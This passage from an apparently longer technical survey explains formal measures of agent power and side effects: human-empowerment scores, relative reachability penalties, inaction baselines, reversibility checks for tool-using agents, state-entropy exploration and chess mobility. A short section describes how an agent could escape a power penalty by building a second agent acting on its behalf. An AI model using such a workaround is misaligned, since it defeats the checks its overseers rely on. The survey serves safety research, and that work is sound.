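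Empowerment gives 1 bit to both the coins and the sure outcomes. A person who picks a coin makes a detectable difference, since anyone can tell from the result which coin they tossed. But if they want gold heads, they will fail half the time. Empowerment is the better measure for someone who defines power as making a detectable difference. The dispositional view defines power as the ability to achieve goals, so the uncertainty of the toss should lower the score.

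An exponent of 2, however, can rank a person with no choice above one with some influence. Station C has one button, which always gives the same outcome. The sum there is 1 and the power is 0 bits, so station C ranks above station B, with −0.64. Empowerment ranks them the other way round, with 0 bits at station C and 0.08 at station B. Unpredictability lowers Heitzig and Potham's score even for people who have no influence over what happens. With four goals and ζ = 2, the lowest possible score is −2 bits, which occurs when all four outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. The score therefore combines how much a person controls with how uncertain their surroundings are, and one might want to measure these separately.

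The measure also accounts for human error, because V is the person's actual chance of success. Suppose each of k options achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means more accurate choices. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, a person has 1.80 bits of power with five options, 2.40 bits with nineteen, and 1.51 bits with a hundred. Power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is nineteen here, whereas empowerment is log₂ k and keeps rising. With errors, W can be lower than empowerment even when ζ = 1. A person who pulls the levers at station A at random achieves each goal half the time and has 0 bits of power, though the station's empowerment is still 1 bit.

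### What changed in 2026

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, kept the outer formula, the logarithm of a sum of powers, but replaced V with a quantity they call goal-attainment capability, C:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the person's present state s already satisfies the goal g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't satisfy it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) is γ times the expected value of C in the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

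This is a form of discounted reachability, in which a slower route counts for less. With γ = 0.99, a goal the person is sure to reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.90. The 2025 paper's equations also had a discount factor, but the paper interpreted V as a plain probability and required that a person who had reached one state in a goal could not later reach another. A goal the person had already met therefore contributed nothing, whereas it now contributes 1.

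The new version also requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person's current state therefore always meets some goal, so the sum is at least 1 and power can't be negative. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated the model of human behaviour from a fixed mixture of habit and imperfect choice. Now they take the model as an input and give a mixture of that kind only as an example in an appendix.

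For worlds whose possible histories branch like a tree, the paper suggests making every state a goal, which avoids distortions from a hand-picked list. In the station example, this adds the starting state to the goals. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.99² = 2.96 for station A and 1 + 4 × (0.4 × 0.99)² = 1.63 for station B. Their powers are 1.57 and 0.70 bits, so station B's power is no longer negative but is still lower than station A's.

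Station C, where the person has no choice, now gets 0.99 bits, because its single outcome is one more goal that the person is sure to meet. The effect grows with the number of states a person passes through. A passenger who cannot control the train and has ten stops ahead would get about 3.3 bits, more than twice the score of the person at station A, even though the passenger's empowerment would be zero. The passenger will achieve any goal of the form "be at the fourth stop", but only because the train goes there anyway. A different list of goals would lower the score, so the result depends heavily on the list.

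The paper's other change is to derive the formula from axioms. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had described the choice of the logarithm as somewhat arbitrary. Four of the new axioms concern how power depends on the capabilities:

- It depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, and not on which goals they are.
- It rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal has the same capability in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
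- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

Together, these axioms force the measure to be an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. Three more axioms determine that function and the terms. The first is a preference for reliability, which means that power rises if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, changing two capabilities from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8 raises the sum of squares from 0.52 to 0.68. The second is that discounting all capabilities by the same factor must not change any ranking, so each term must be C^ζ, where C is the capability for that goal and ζ is above 1. The third applies when a person faces two unconnected situations and each goal is a pair with one part in each situation. Power in the combined situation must then equal the sum of the powers in the two situations. The capability for a pair is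 the product of the capabilities for its parts, so the sum over pairs is the product of the two separate sums, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Someone who thinks two half-chances are worth as much as one certainty would set ζ = 1, and the derivation gives them no reason not to, because it assumes a preference for reliability.

The axioms leave the exact value of ζ open, and the paper argues for 2. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, their power is log₂ k. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, one might say that nature has all the power, and symmetry would suggest a score of −log₂ k. The formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which matches only if ζ = 2. But this argument depends on a negative score, and the paper rules those out by requiring every state to belong to a goal. The paper also points out that ζ = 2 links the measure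 to a known variant of entropy and gives a simple formula for a related version of empowerment that subtracts the uncertainty Ent(S | A) from the information. These two reasons concern mathematical convenience, so how much a goal with a reliability of 0.4 should count remains a matter of judgement.

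## How is a loss of reachability measured?

A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. AI researchers call such damage a side effect, and a designer can't list every possible side effect in advance. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) instead proposed a general penalty for every state that has become harder for the agent to reach than it would have been under a chosen baseline. The economics of irreversible decisions also puts a price on lost options, but there the decision-maker bears the loss, whereas the robot has no use for the vase.

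### How easily one state leads to another

Let N_π(x; y) be the number of steps an agent takes to get from state x to state y if it follows policy π. The number is infinite if it never arrives. The *discounted reachability* of y from x is

R_γ(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N_π(x; y)]

where γ is a discount factor, as in Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability, and E is the average over chance events. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. With γ = 0.9, a state three certain steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

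As γ approaches 1, delay matters less, and R_γ(x; y) approaches the greatest probability of ever reaching y from x. This *undiscounted reachability* is the reliability of y with an unlimited horizon. It is 1 for the room behind the door that sticks one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, the room's reachability is 0.89, compared with 0.9 if the door never stuck.

### The penalty for a broken vase

Let s be the agent's current state and b the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the average shortfall over the set S of all states:

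d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Because of the maximum with zero, a state that has become easier to reach can't make up for one that has become harder to reach. The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × d(s; b), where the designer sets β.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of four positions and a vase is either intact or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all eight, since it could still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only four. Without discounting, the shortfall is 1 for each of the four lost states and 0 for the others, so the penalty is the average, 4/8 = 0.5.

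A plain count would have worked just as well here, because it falls from eight to four. The same is true in any deterministic world if the agent could get from the baseline state to its current state. Everything it can reach now was then also reachable from the baseline, so it cannot have gained any options.

The two measures can disagree if the current state can't be reached from the baseline state. Suppose the vase stands in front of a side door that is open only at the first moment. If the robot rushes through, it knocks over the vase, and the door locks behind it but still opens from the inside. The side room has four positions, bringing the total to twelve states, leaving out the opening moment because the robot can't return to it. A robot that waited can reach the eight states in the main room. The robot in the side room can also reach eight, four there and four in the main room with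 the vase broken, so both have three bits of empowerment over a long enough horizon. But the robot that rushed through has lost the four states with an intact vase, so its penalty is 4/12, or one third.

Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example with two vases. An agent that has broken only the first vase can reach as many states as one that has broken only the second, but each has a penalty of 1/4 when measured against the other. For the same reason, they decided against penalising a fall in empowerment, since an agent could make up for cutting off some states by opening up as many others.

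### What to compare the present with

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which is easy to know. But the world can change without the agent. Suppose a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi, so it is penalized for something it did not do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

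The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. To find this state, the agent has to simulate a history that didn't happen. The inaction baseline can also encourage *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own work. Suppose the object on the belt is a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. An agent penalized for any difference from the default outcome can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability without discounting avoids this, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach the states in which the vase is broken. With heavy discounting and a long task, offsetting can return, because the extra time needed to reach those states adds a small penalty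 at every step.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses this baseline for a penalty based on learned values, because the agent is then penalized only once for each effect and not at all for doing nothing. Earlier actions become part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to reverse them.

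An agent should sometimes reverse the effects of its own actions, though. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty can include delayed effects if the agent simulates what would follow from each action, but the agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the agent never left home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

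Both inaction baselines also work only if doing nothing is harmless. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to limit the effects of AI systems, repeat Krakovna's example of a self-driving car on a curve. If the car does nothing, it crashes, and almost any damage it does will look acceptable compared with a crash.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in 2018 with a simple learning agent that stores a value for every action in every state. In the first world, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A route two moves longer pushes the box to the side, where the agent can still push it back. The agent's performance is measured by a score it never sees, which equals its reward minus ten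 points if the box ends in a corner. The longer route scores 43 and the shorter one 35.

The other two worlds have the conveyor belt, carrying either sushi or a vase. The agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase and nothing for removing the sushi. The experiment compared undiscounted relative reachability with two older penalties. One measures how far the agent and the object are from where they would be in the baseline state. The other, a reset penalty, measures how hard it is to return to the starting state.

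| Penalty | Baseline | Box | Vase on belt | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | safe | safe | safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Distance | Starting state | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Reset | Starting state | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

The reset penalty failed in the box world because, after every push, the agent and the box can't both get back to their original places. Even a careful push incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent took the short route. Relative reachability still penalized the short route more, because a box in a corner rules out more states than a box that the agent can move again. With this penalty, the agent took the careful route for values of β from 0.05 to 2.

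These results, averaged over five runs, show that the penalty works in worlds that illustrate the faults it was designed to fix. Krakovna and colleagues also calculated the penalties with full knowledge of each world, which the agent would not have elsewhere.

### Too many states, all with equal weight

The formula requires a list of all states and the reachability of each one from both the current state and the baseline. Twenty objects that can each be in ten places have 10²⁰ arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the full calculation is impractical beyond grid worlds, and suggest using a smaller set of representative states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a policy paper, argues that reachability measures in general are hard to apply to advanced AI agents because these agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

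The formula also gives each state the same weight. With several vases that can break independently, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the undiscounted penalty after k breakages is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first breakage adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty always increases with damage, as Krakovna and colleagues require, but the agent soon has very little reason to avoid breaking the next vase. The logarithm of the number of reachable states avoids this problem because it falls by one bit with each breakage.

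Equal weights also make an object's importance depend on how many situations it can be in within the model. Suppose a teaspoon can be in any of ten drawers or lost for good. Losing it removes ten of its eleven possible situations, for a penalty of 0.91, while breaking an heirloom vase has a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Someone would then have to judge which states matter, and the original penalty was meant to save designers some of that work.

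### Judging the present by future tasks

Side effects matter in the 2020 paper because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. So the *future tasks* approach gives the agent a bonus for every possible later task it could still do. Each task is to reach one particular state, and the bonus is the average discounted reachability of these states, multiplied by a constant. Average optimal value extends this idea to a wider range of goals.

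On its own, this bonus rewards the agent for interfering, because taking the sushi from the person keeps more tasks possible. The paper therefore adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the inaction baseline and pursues the same task. The real agent gets the bonus for a task only when both agents have completed it. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs m, the value of the task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. If the person has already eaten the sushi in the baseline world, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

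For the same task, the relative reachability penalty is γᵐ minus that smaller value. The real agent's actions don't affect γᵐ, so raising the value of the task lowers the penalty by the same amount. The two methods therefore create the same incentives in a deterministic world when they use the same baseline. The new approach adds a formal definition of interference and a proof that the agent has no incentive to interfere if the world is deterministic.

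The experiments reused the sushi and box worlds and added one with a vase on the shortest path and two with boxes and coins. In the coin worlds, the agent has to collect every coin, and each coin disappears when collected. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
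|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

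Collecting a coin makes the starting state unreachable, so the return bonus no longer discouraged the agent from pushing boxes against walls. The exact future tasks method avoided this but ran out of memory with three boxes. The learned version replaces the full list of states with a neural network and a sample of visited states. It could handle three boxes, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without any bonus.

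The method can weight some tasks more than others, but the experiments made every state equally likely to be the next goal. Chance events also remain a problem. Suppose a person who enters the room knocks over the vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. To do this, it has to compare its own behaviour with inaction under the same chance outcomes, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

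### Undoing the actions of software agents

Recent methods for AI agents that use software tools avoid the sum over states by checking whether each action can be undone. In Kang, Cho and colleagues' *POLAR* (2026), a person records in advance which tool calls can reverse or partly compensate for others. The system scores a planned series of calls by its least reversible step and blocks the plan if the score is below 0.8. This resembles the older reset penalties more than relative reachability, since a plan with one irreversible step scores the same as a plan with ten.

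Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on the airline tasks, but fell by as much as 0.24 on the shop tasks. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so these figures mostly show how the check affects the amount of work completed.

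Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent for their own scheme, which sorts tool calls into five classes by how far they can be undone. One of their tests runs into the same problem as the starting-state baseline. An agent edits a file, a colleague makes further changes, and the agent then restores its saved copy, which returns the file to its starting state but erases the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The classes also depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with AI help, his ratings matched the draft list for only 75 of 148.

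### Why the penalty does not limit power

Relative reachability has no term for gains, so it does not penalize an agent for increasing its power. A related penalty, *attainable utility preservation*, applies when an agent becomes either more or less able to pursue a set of other goals. But Naiff and Goel cite an argument by Stuart Armstrong that an agent could avoid the penalty for gains by building a second agent that acts on its behalf.

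Naiff and Goel also argue that a sufficiently powerful agent could do drastic things and still keep its own options open. Without discounting, a robot that could rebuild any vase exactly would receive no penalty for breaking one. The same would be true of a robot that could demolish a house and rebuild it. Because the formula counts only what the robot itself can reach, a family could lose their home for years without increasing the penalty.

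## Is visiting many states the same as being able to reach them?

Reachable sets, empowerment and relative reachability all describe what an agent could do. *State-entropy maximisation* instead scores the visits an agent actually makes, and chooses the policy that spreads them as evenly as possible over states. Researchers use it mainly to train agents before giving them a task, because an agent that goes everywhere will find a reward wherever it is.

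The score depends on the policy's *visit distribution*, d_π(s), the share of its visits that go to each state:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s)

Here s_t is the state after t steps, the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …, and γ is a discount factor. If we stop the agent at each time t with probability 1 − γ, then d_π(s) is the probability that it stops in s. Some researchers instead use the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Either way, the objective is the entropy of the distribution.

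In the building with a junction J and three rooms, an agent that can stay where it is can spend a quarter of its time in each place, for a visit entropy of 2 bits. If it has to move at every step, it must return to J after every room. Its maximum visit entropy is then 1.79 bits, which it gets by spending half its time at J and a sixth in each room. It can still reach all four places, so even the maximum visit entropy can be lower than the logarithm of the number of reachable states in a deterministic world.

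Mutti and Restelli (2019), in *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies*, give the exact condition for an agent to visit all states equally often in the long run. For every state, the probabilities of entering it from each possible previous state must sum to 1. One of their test worlds is a chain of ten states in which one action moves the agent up one state and the other returns it to the bottom. One time in ten, each action has the other's effect. The agent can enter the second state only from the bottom, with a probability of at most 0.9, so it cannot visit all states equally often. Their best policies still reached 98% of the maximum entropy.

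The chain also shows how state entropy differs from action entropy. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes MaxEnt RL, in which the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its choice of action in each state. An agent that picks its actions in the chain completely at random has the greatest possible action entropy. But it reaches the top only after nine climbs in a row, so it spends about one step in 512 there, and the entropy of its state visits is only 60% of the maximum.

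### Why averaging two policies can spoil both

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) showed that searching for the best policy by adjusting the policy directly is awkward. Its counterexample has six states and two actions. Suppose an agent in a world of this size moves left or right twice, then stays at the far left, the middle or the far right. It ends in the middle if it makes one move in each direction.

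One policy starts by going left with probability 1/3. After a left it always goes left again, and after a right it chooses either direction with equal probability. It ends in each of the three places with probability 1/3, and so does its mirror image, which starts by going right with probability 1/3. Averaging the two policies' probabilities at each junction gives a new policy that starts in either direction with equal probability and then repeats its first move with probability 3/4. It ends at the far left and the far right with probability 3/8 each, and in the middle with probability 1/4. As γ approaches 1, almost all visits are to these end states, so the entropy of its visits is about 1.56 bits, compared with 1.58 for each of the original policies.

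Entropy is therefore not a concave function of the policy. For a concave function, the score of an average is never below the average of the scores, so a search that can no longer improve has found the best answer. Without concavity, the search can stop at a policy that isn't the best.

The problem goes away if one searches over visit distributions. Let d(s, a) be the share of visits in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let p₀(s) be the chance that it starts in s. A distribution is achievable exactly when no share is negative and, for every state,

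Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s plus arrivals from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so the average of two achievable distributions is also achievable. Since entropy is concave in the distribution, the search is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well when the world is small and its transition probabilities are known.

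The distribution then gives the policy, in which the agent takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′). In the example, an agent could toss a coin at the start and follow one of the two policies to the end. Its visits would be the average of the two policies' visits, a third in each place. A single policy has the same visits if it starts in either direction equally often and repeats its first move two times in three, rather than three in four.

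### Planning for the rarely visited

In a large or unknown world, nobody can write down all these equations. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm needs only two tools, one that estimates how often a policy visits each state and one that finds a good policy for a given reward. It keeps a growing mixture of policies, and at the start of each run the agent picks one of them at random and follows it throughout. The algorithm begins with any policy and then repeats four steps:

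1. Estimate the visit distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward that is higher the less often the mixture visits it, roughly −log₂ d(s). A state with half the visits earns 1, and one with a thousandth of the visits earns about 10.
3. Find a policy that does well on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and scale down the weights of the others to make room.

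The reward in step 2 is the slope of the entropy, so each new policy moves the mixture in the direction that raises entropy fastest. A small constant added to d(s) keeps the reward finite for states that the mixture has never visited. No single policy has to spread its visits across many states. If three doors lead to three rooms with no way out, each policy can go straight to one room, and the policies in the mixture can together cover all three.

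Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture can get arbitrarily close to the maximum entropy, but their guarantee for entropy is very conservative. In a world of 100 states, their formula gives about 25 million rounds to come within 0.1 (in natural-log units) of the maximum.

In their experiments, they tried the method on two small control problems and on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, using a close relative of the entropy objective that pushes harder towards unvisited states. A few rounds were enough to help. The mixture's entropy rose from round to round and passed that of an agent moving at random. As the mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. They measured only coverage and compared the method only with random movement.

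### Entropy from control and entropy from luck

Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits the entropy of the state after H steps into two parts:

Ent(S_H) = I(A ; S_H) + Ent(S_H | A)

Final-state entropy has two parts, one from the agent's actions and one from noise. In a world without chance, the noise part is zero, so the greatest possible final-state entropy is the agent's empowerment, log₂ |R_H(s)|. With chance, an agent can raise the entropy by increasing either part.

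The two stations show how much the parts can differ. Station A has two levers that always work, and station B has four buttons, each of which produces its own outcome only 40% of the time.

| Behaviour | Outcome entropy | From actions | Leftover noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A, levers at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Station B, always the same button | 1.92 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Station B, buttons at random | 2 | 0.08 | 1.92 |

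An agent that maximises outcome entropy would choose station B, where it has almost no control. Even pressing the same button every time there gives it nearly twice the entropy that perfect control gives at station A.

Researchers call the extreme case the "noisy TV" problem. If a television shows random static and the agent's camera registers every picture as a different state, the agent can visit many states just by watching television. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, say that their entropy-maximising method is poorly suited to such problems.

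Whether this counts as a fault depends on the purpose. Someone who wants data about the world may not care whether the agent or a gust of wind opened the door, since the agent sees the next room in both cases. But noise can also keep the agent from getting the data that matter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state world in which one fact about how it works is unknown. At the start, the agent can run a test that reveals the fact or jump to a random state, which reveals nothing. Every policy that maximises visit entropy makes the random jump and stays where it lands. The test always gives the same result in any one version of the world, so it does not spread the agent's visits.

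Viteri and colleagues measure the loss by how well someone could reproduce the test's result from the agent's records. In the worst case, the error is 1/2, the same as a coin flip. They designed the world to expose this flaw and studied only perfectly optimised policies, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in practice.

### The door that locks

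In a world where some moves are irreversible, empowerment and visit entropy can recommend opposite behaviour even if nothing is random.

Suppose a hall, a library and a kitchen each have doors to the other two. The hall also has a door to a vault, which locks behind anyone who enters. The agent starts in the hall and may stay where it is at any step.

| | Hall | Library | Kitchen | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
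| Places the agent can be after one step | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step empowerment, in bits | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Share of visits, agent that keeps its options open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of visits, agent that seeks coverage | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that looks one step ahead and wants as many options as possible stays in the hall, so its visit entropy is zero. With a longer horizon, the three ordinary rooms tie at four reachable places each, so the agent might wander between them. It would still never enter the vault, because it can reach only one place from there.

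The agent that seeks coverage has to enter the vault, because it can get at most 1.58 bits from three rooms and 2 from all four. With γ = 0.9, it gets the full 2 bits if, from the hall, it enters the vault with probability 1/9 and otherwise goes to the library or the kitchen with equal probability. From either of those, it returns to the hall one time in three and otherwise stays put. On average, this agent is locked in after 33 steps, and from then on it has no options. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, enters the vault on only about 1% of its steps from the hall, but it also gets locked in eventually.

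Getting trapped may do no harm during training. Hazan and colleagues assume that an agent in an unknown world can start again after a fixed number of steps, so it would lose only the rest of that run, but a robot in a real building may not be able to start again.

An agent that keeps control can also lose the chance to learn something. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once, at an unknown time, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and the agent can change its digit by pressing buttons. An agent that maximises its average empowerment always chooses play, which gives it one bit of control whenever the display is active. But it loses its only direct way to find out whether the alarm will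 ever ring, and as long as the alarm stays silent, it can't tell whether it will ring later. Maximising empowerment therefore leads the agent to keep control of a display from which it has nothing left to learn.

### Chasing a reward that moves

The reward −log₂ d(s) depends on the agent's own behaviour, so a rare state's reward drops once the agent learns to visit it. Hazan and colleagues deal with this by keeping every old policy in the mixture. Mutti and Restelli found this method effective but slow to converge on chains like the one above.

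Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, instead let the agent see the statistics behind the reward, such as how often it has visited each state. This makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent observes. In a maze test, agents that maximised state entropy covered more of the maze with this information than without it.

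Many methods save effort by reusing stored experience, but that experience comes from many past policies, so its entropy can be high even when the current policy covers few states. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) avoids this error by solving a version of the convex problem over visit distributions, using data from any source. In 100 runs on random worlds with 20 states and four actions, it was the only method reusing data that converged to the policy with the greatest entropy. A method that used only fresh data from the current policy could also converge to it, but needed about a hundred times as many samples.

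Adamczyk and colleagues' method, EVE, avoids running the policy to estimate its visits. It computes the answer from the transition probabilities, by solving an equation for a value q(s, a) for each state and action:

q(s, a) = ½ log E[e^q(s′, a′)] − ½ log Σ P(s, a | s̄, ā) e^(−q(s̄, ā))

Here (s′, a′) is what comes next if the agent follows a reference policy, and the sum runs over the pairs (s̄, ā) that could have come just before. The value is high if the action leads to places with high values, and low if many other situations lead into it. EVE starts with a guess for q and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The new policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by e^q and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. The equation includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy, so EVE then uses the new policy as the reference and repeats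 the process until the two policies match.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on a grid with four moves and a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. Averaged over five initializations, EVE came close to the maximum entropy over states and actions, which is the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs. It did better than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and several methods that estimate visits by running the policy, and it took fewer updates. But EVE requires a deterministic environment, and the proof that it converges assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. The cliff grid meets that condition because falling returns the agent to the start, but the vault doesn't meet it.

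### Did coverage help with later tasks?

Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that EVE would be good preparation for later tasks, but their experiment doesn't test this. Mutti and Restelli ran such a test in a world made of two chains joined together. Their agents spent 3,000 steps learning to explore, then used the resulting policy to collect between 10 and 100 steps of data. They had to learn from that data alone how to reach the state that a random policy visits least. Data from all three exploration methods, including Hazan and colleagues', led to better results than data from a random policy.

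Creus Castanyer and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states to the task reward. In a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated moves, agents without the bonus never earned a reward, while several that received the bonus and could see their visit counts learned to reach the goal almost every time. But the gains depended on the learning algorithm. On the hardest version of another test, DeepSea, the approach scored 0.42 with one algorithm and below 0.1 with two others. The 0.42 score also varied widely between runs.

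These tests cover only a few tasks. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, ask for a guarantee that the data an agent collects will be enough to optimise any later reward. An older approach gives this guarantee for small worlds, but the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states divided by η, the agent's best chance of getting to the state that is hardest to reach. If there are 100 states and the agent can reach one of them at best one time in a thousand, that ratio is 100,000, so a single nearly unreachable state can make the guarantee useless.

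Amortila and colleagues' objective compares the agent's mixture of policies with every rival policy. For each state and action the rival visits, it computes how many times more often the rival goes there than the mixture does, then averages these ratios over the rival's own visits. Lower scores are better, and a mixture that visits everything at least a tenth as often as any rival scores at most 10. If no policy can reach a state often, that state has little weight in the averages, so the agent's score suffers little if it rarely goes there.

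Lee and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on later tasks, using a standard benchmark of twelve tasks for simulated robots, such as getting a walker to run or an arm to reach a target. Each agent trained for two million steps without any reward and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. Over ten runs per task, SEMDICE adapted better than the other methods based on state entropy and better than methods that reward an agent for surprising observations.

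SEMDICE did worse than CIC, which teaches the agent distinct skills by maximising the mutual information between its choice of skill and its observations. That objective is much closer to empowerment than to coverage. Lee and colleagues think part of the gap may come from CIC's better way of summarising observations, which they hope to add to SEMDICE.

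## Does a game program play well by keeping more moves available?

Unlike an agent exploring a maze or a building, a player in a game such as chess faces an opponent who chooses every second move. Even so, game programmers have used a simple count of options since 1950. A player's *mobility* is the number of legal moves the player has in a position. In chess, different legal moves always lead to different positions, so mobility is the size of the player's one-step reachable set, and the base-2 logarithm of mobility is the player's one-step empowerment. A player with 30 legal moves, about the usual number, has 4.9 bits of one-step empowerment.

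### Mobility in Shannon's formula

No program can follow every line of play to the end of a chess game, so Shannon proposed that a program should look a few moves ahead and then score the positions it finds there. His example of a scoring formula was

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses. M is mobility, the number of legal moves, and ten extra moves are worth one pawn.

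Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates and thought every principle of this kind probably had counterexamples. He also limited the formula to quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for one move. Mobility can mislead in the same way, because a check may cut the opponent's legal moves from thirty to two or three for one turn and achieve nothing else.

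### Slater's count of master games

In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Eliot Slater estimated the value of mobility from master games played between 1914 and 1933. He scored a type of position from −1 to +1 with the formula (w − b)/(w + d + b), where White won w of the games that reached it, drew d and lost b. An advantage of one pawn at move 20 was worth +0.27 if White had it and −0.21 if Black did. But only 98 of 350 games had a material advantage by then, so a program would need a finer guide than material for most of its moves.

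For that guide, Slater took 380 games in which neither player had won material by move 20 and compared the players' mobility. The online transcription of his paper garbles the formula for the mobility advantage M, printing only a difference. Since Slater gives M the same limits of −1 and +1, he almost certainly divided by the total:

M = (White's moves − Black's moves) / (White's moves + Black's moves)

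The results lay close to a straight line:

f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

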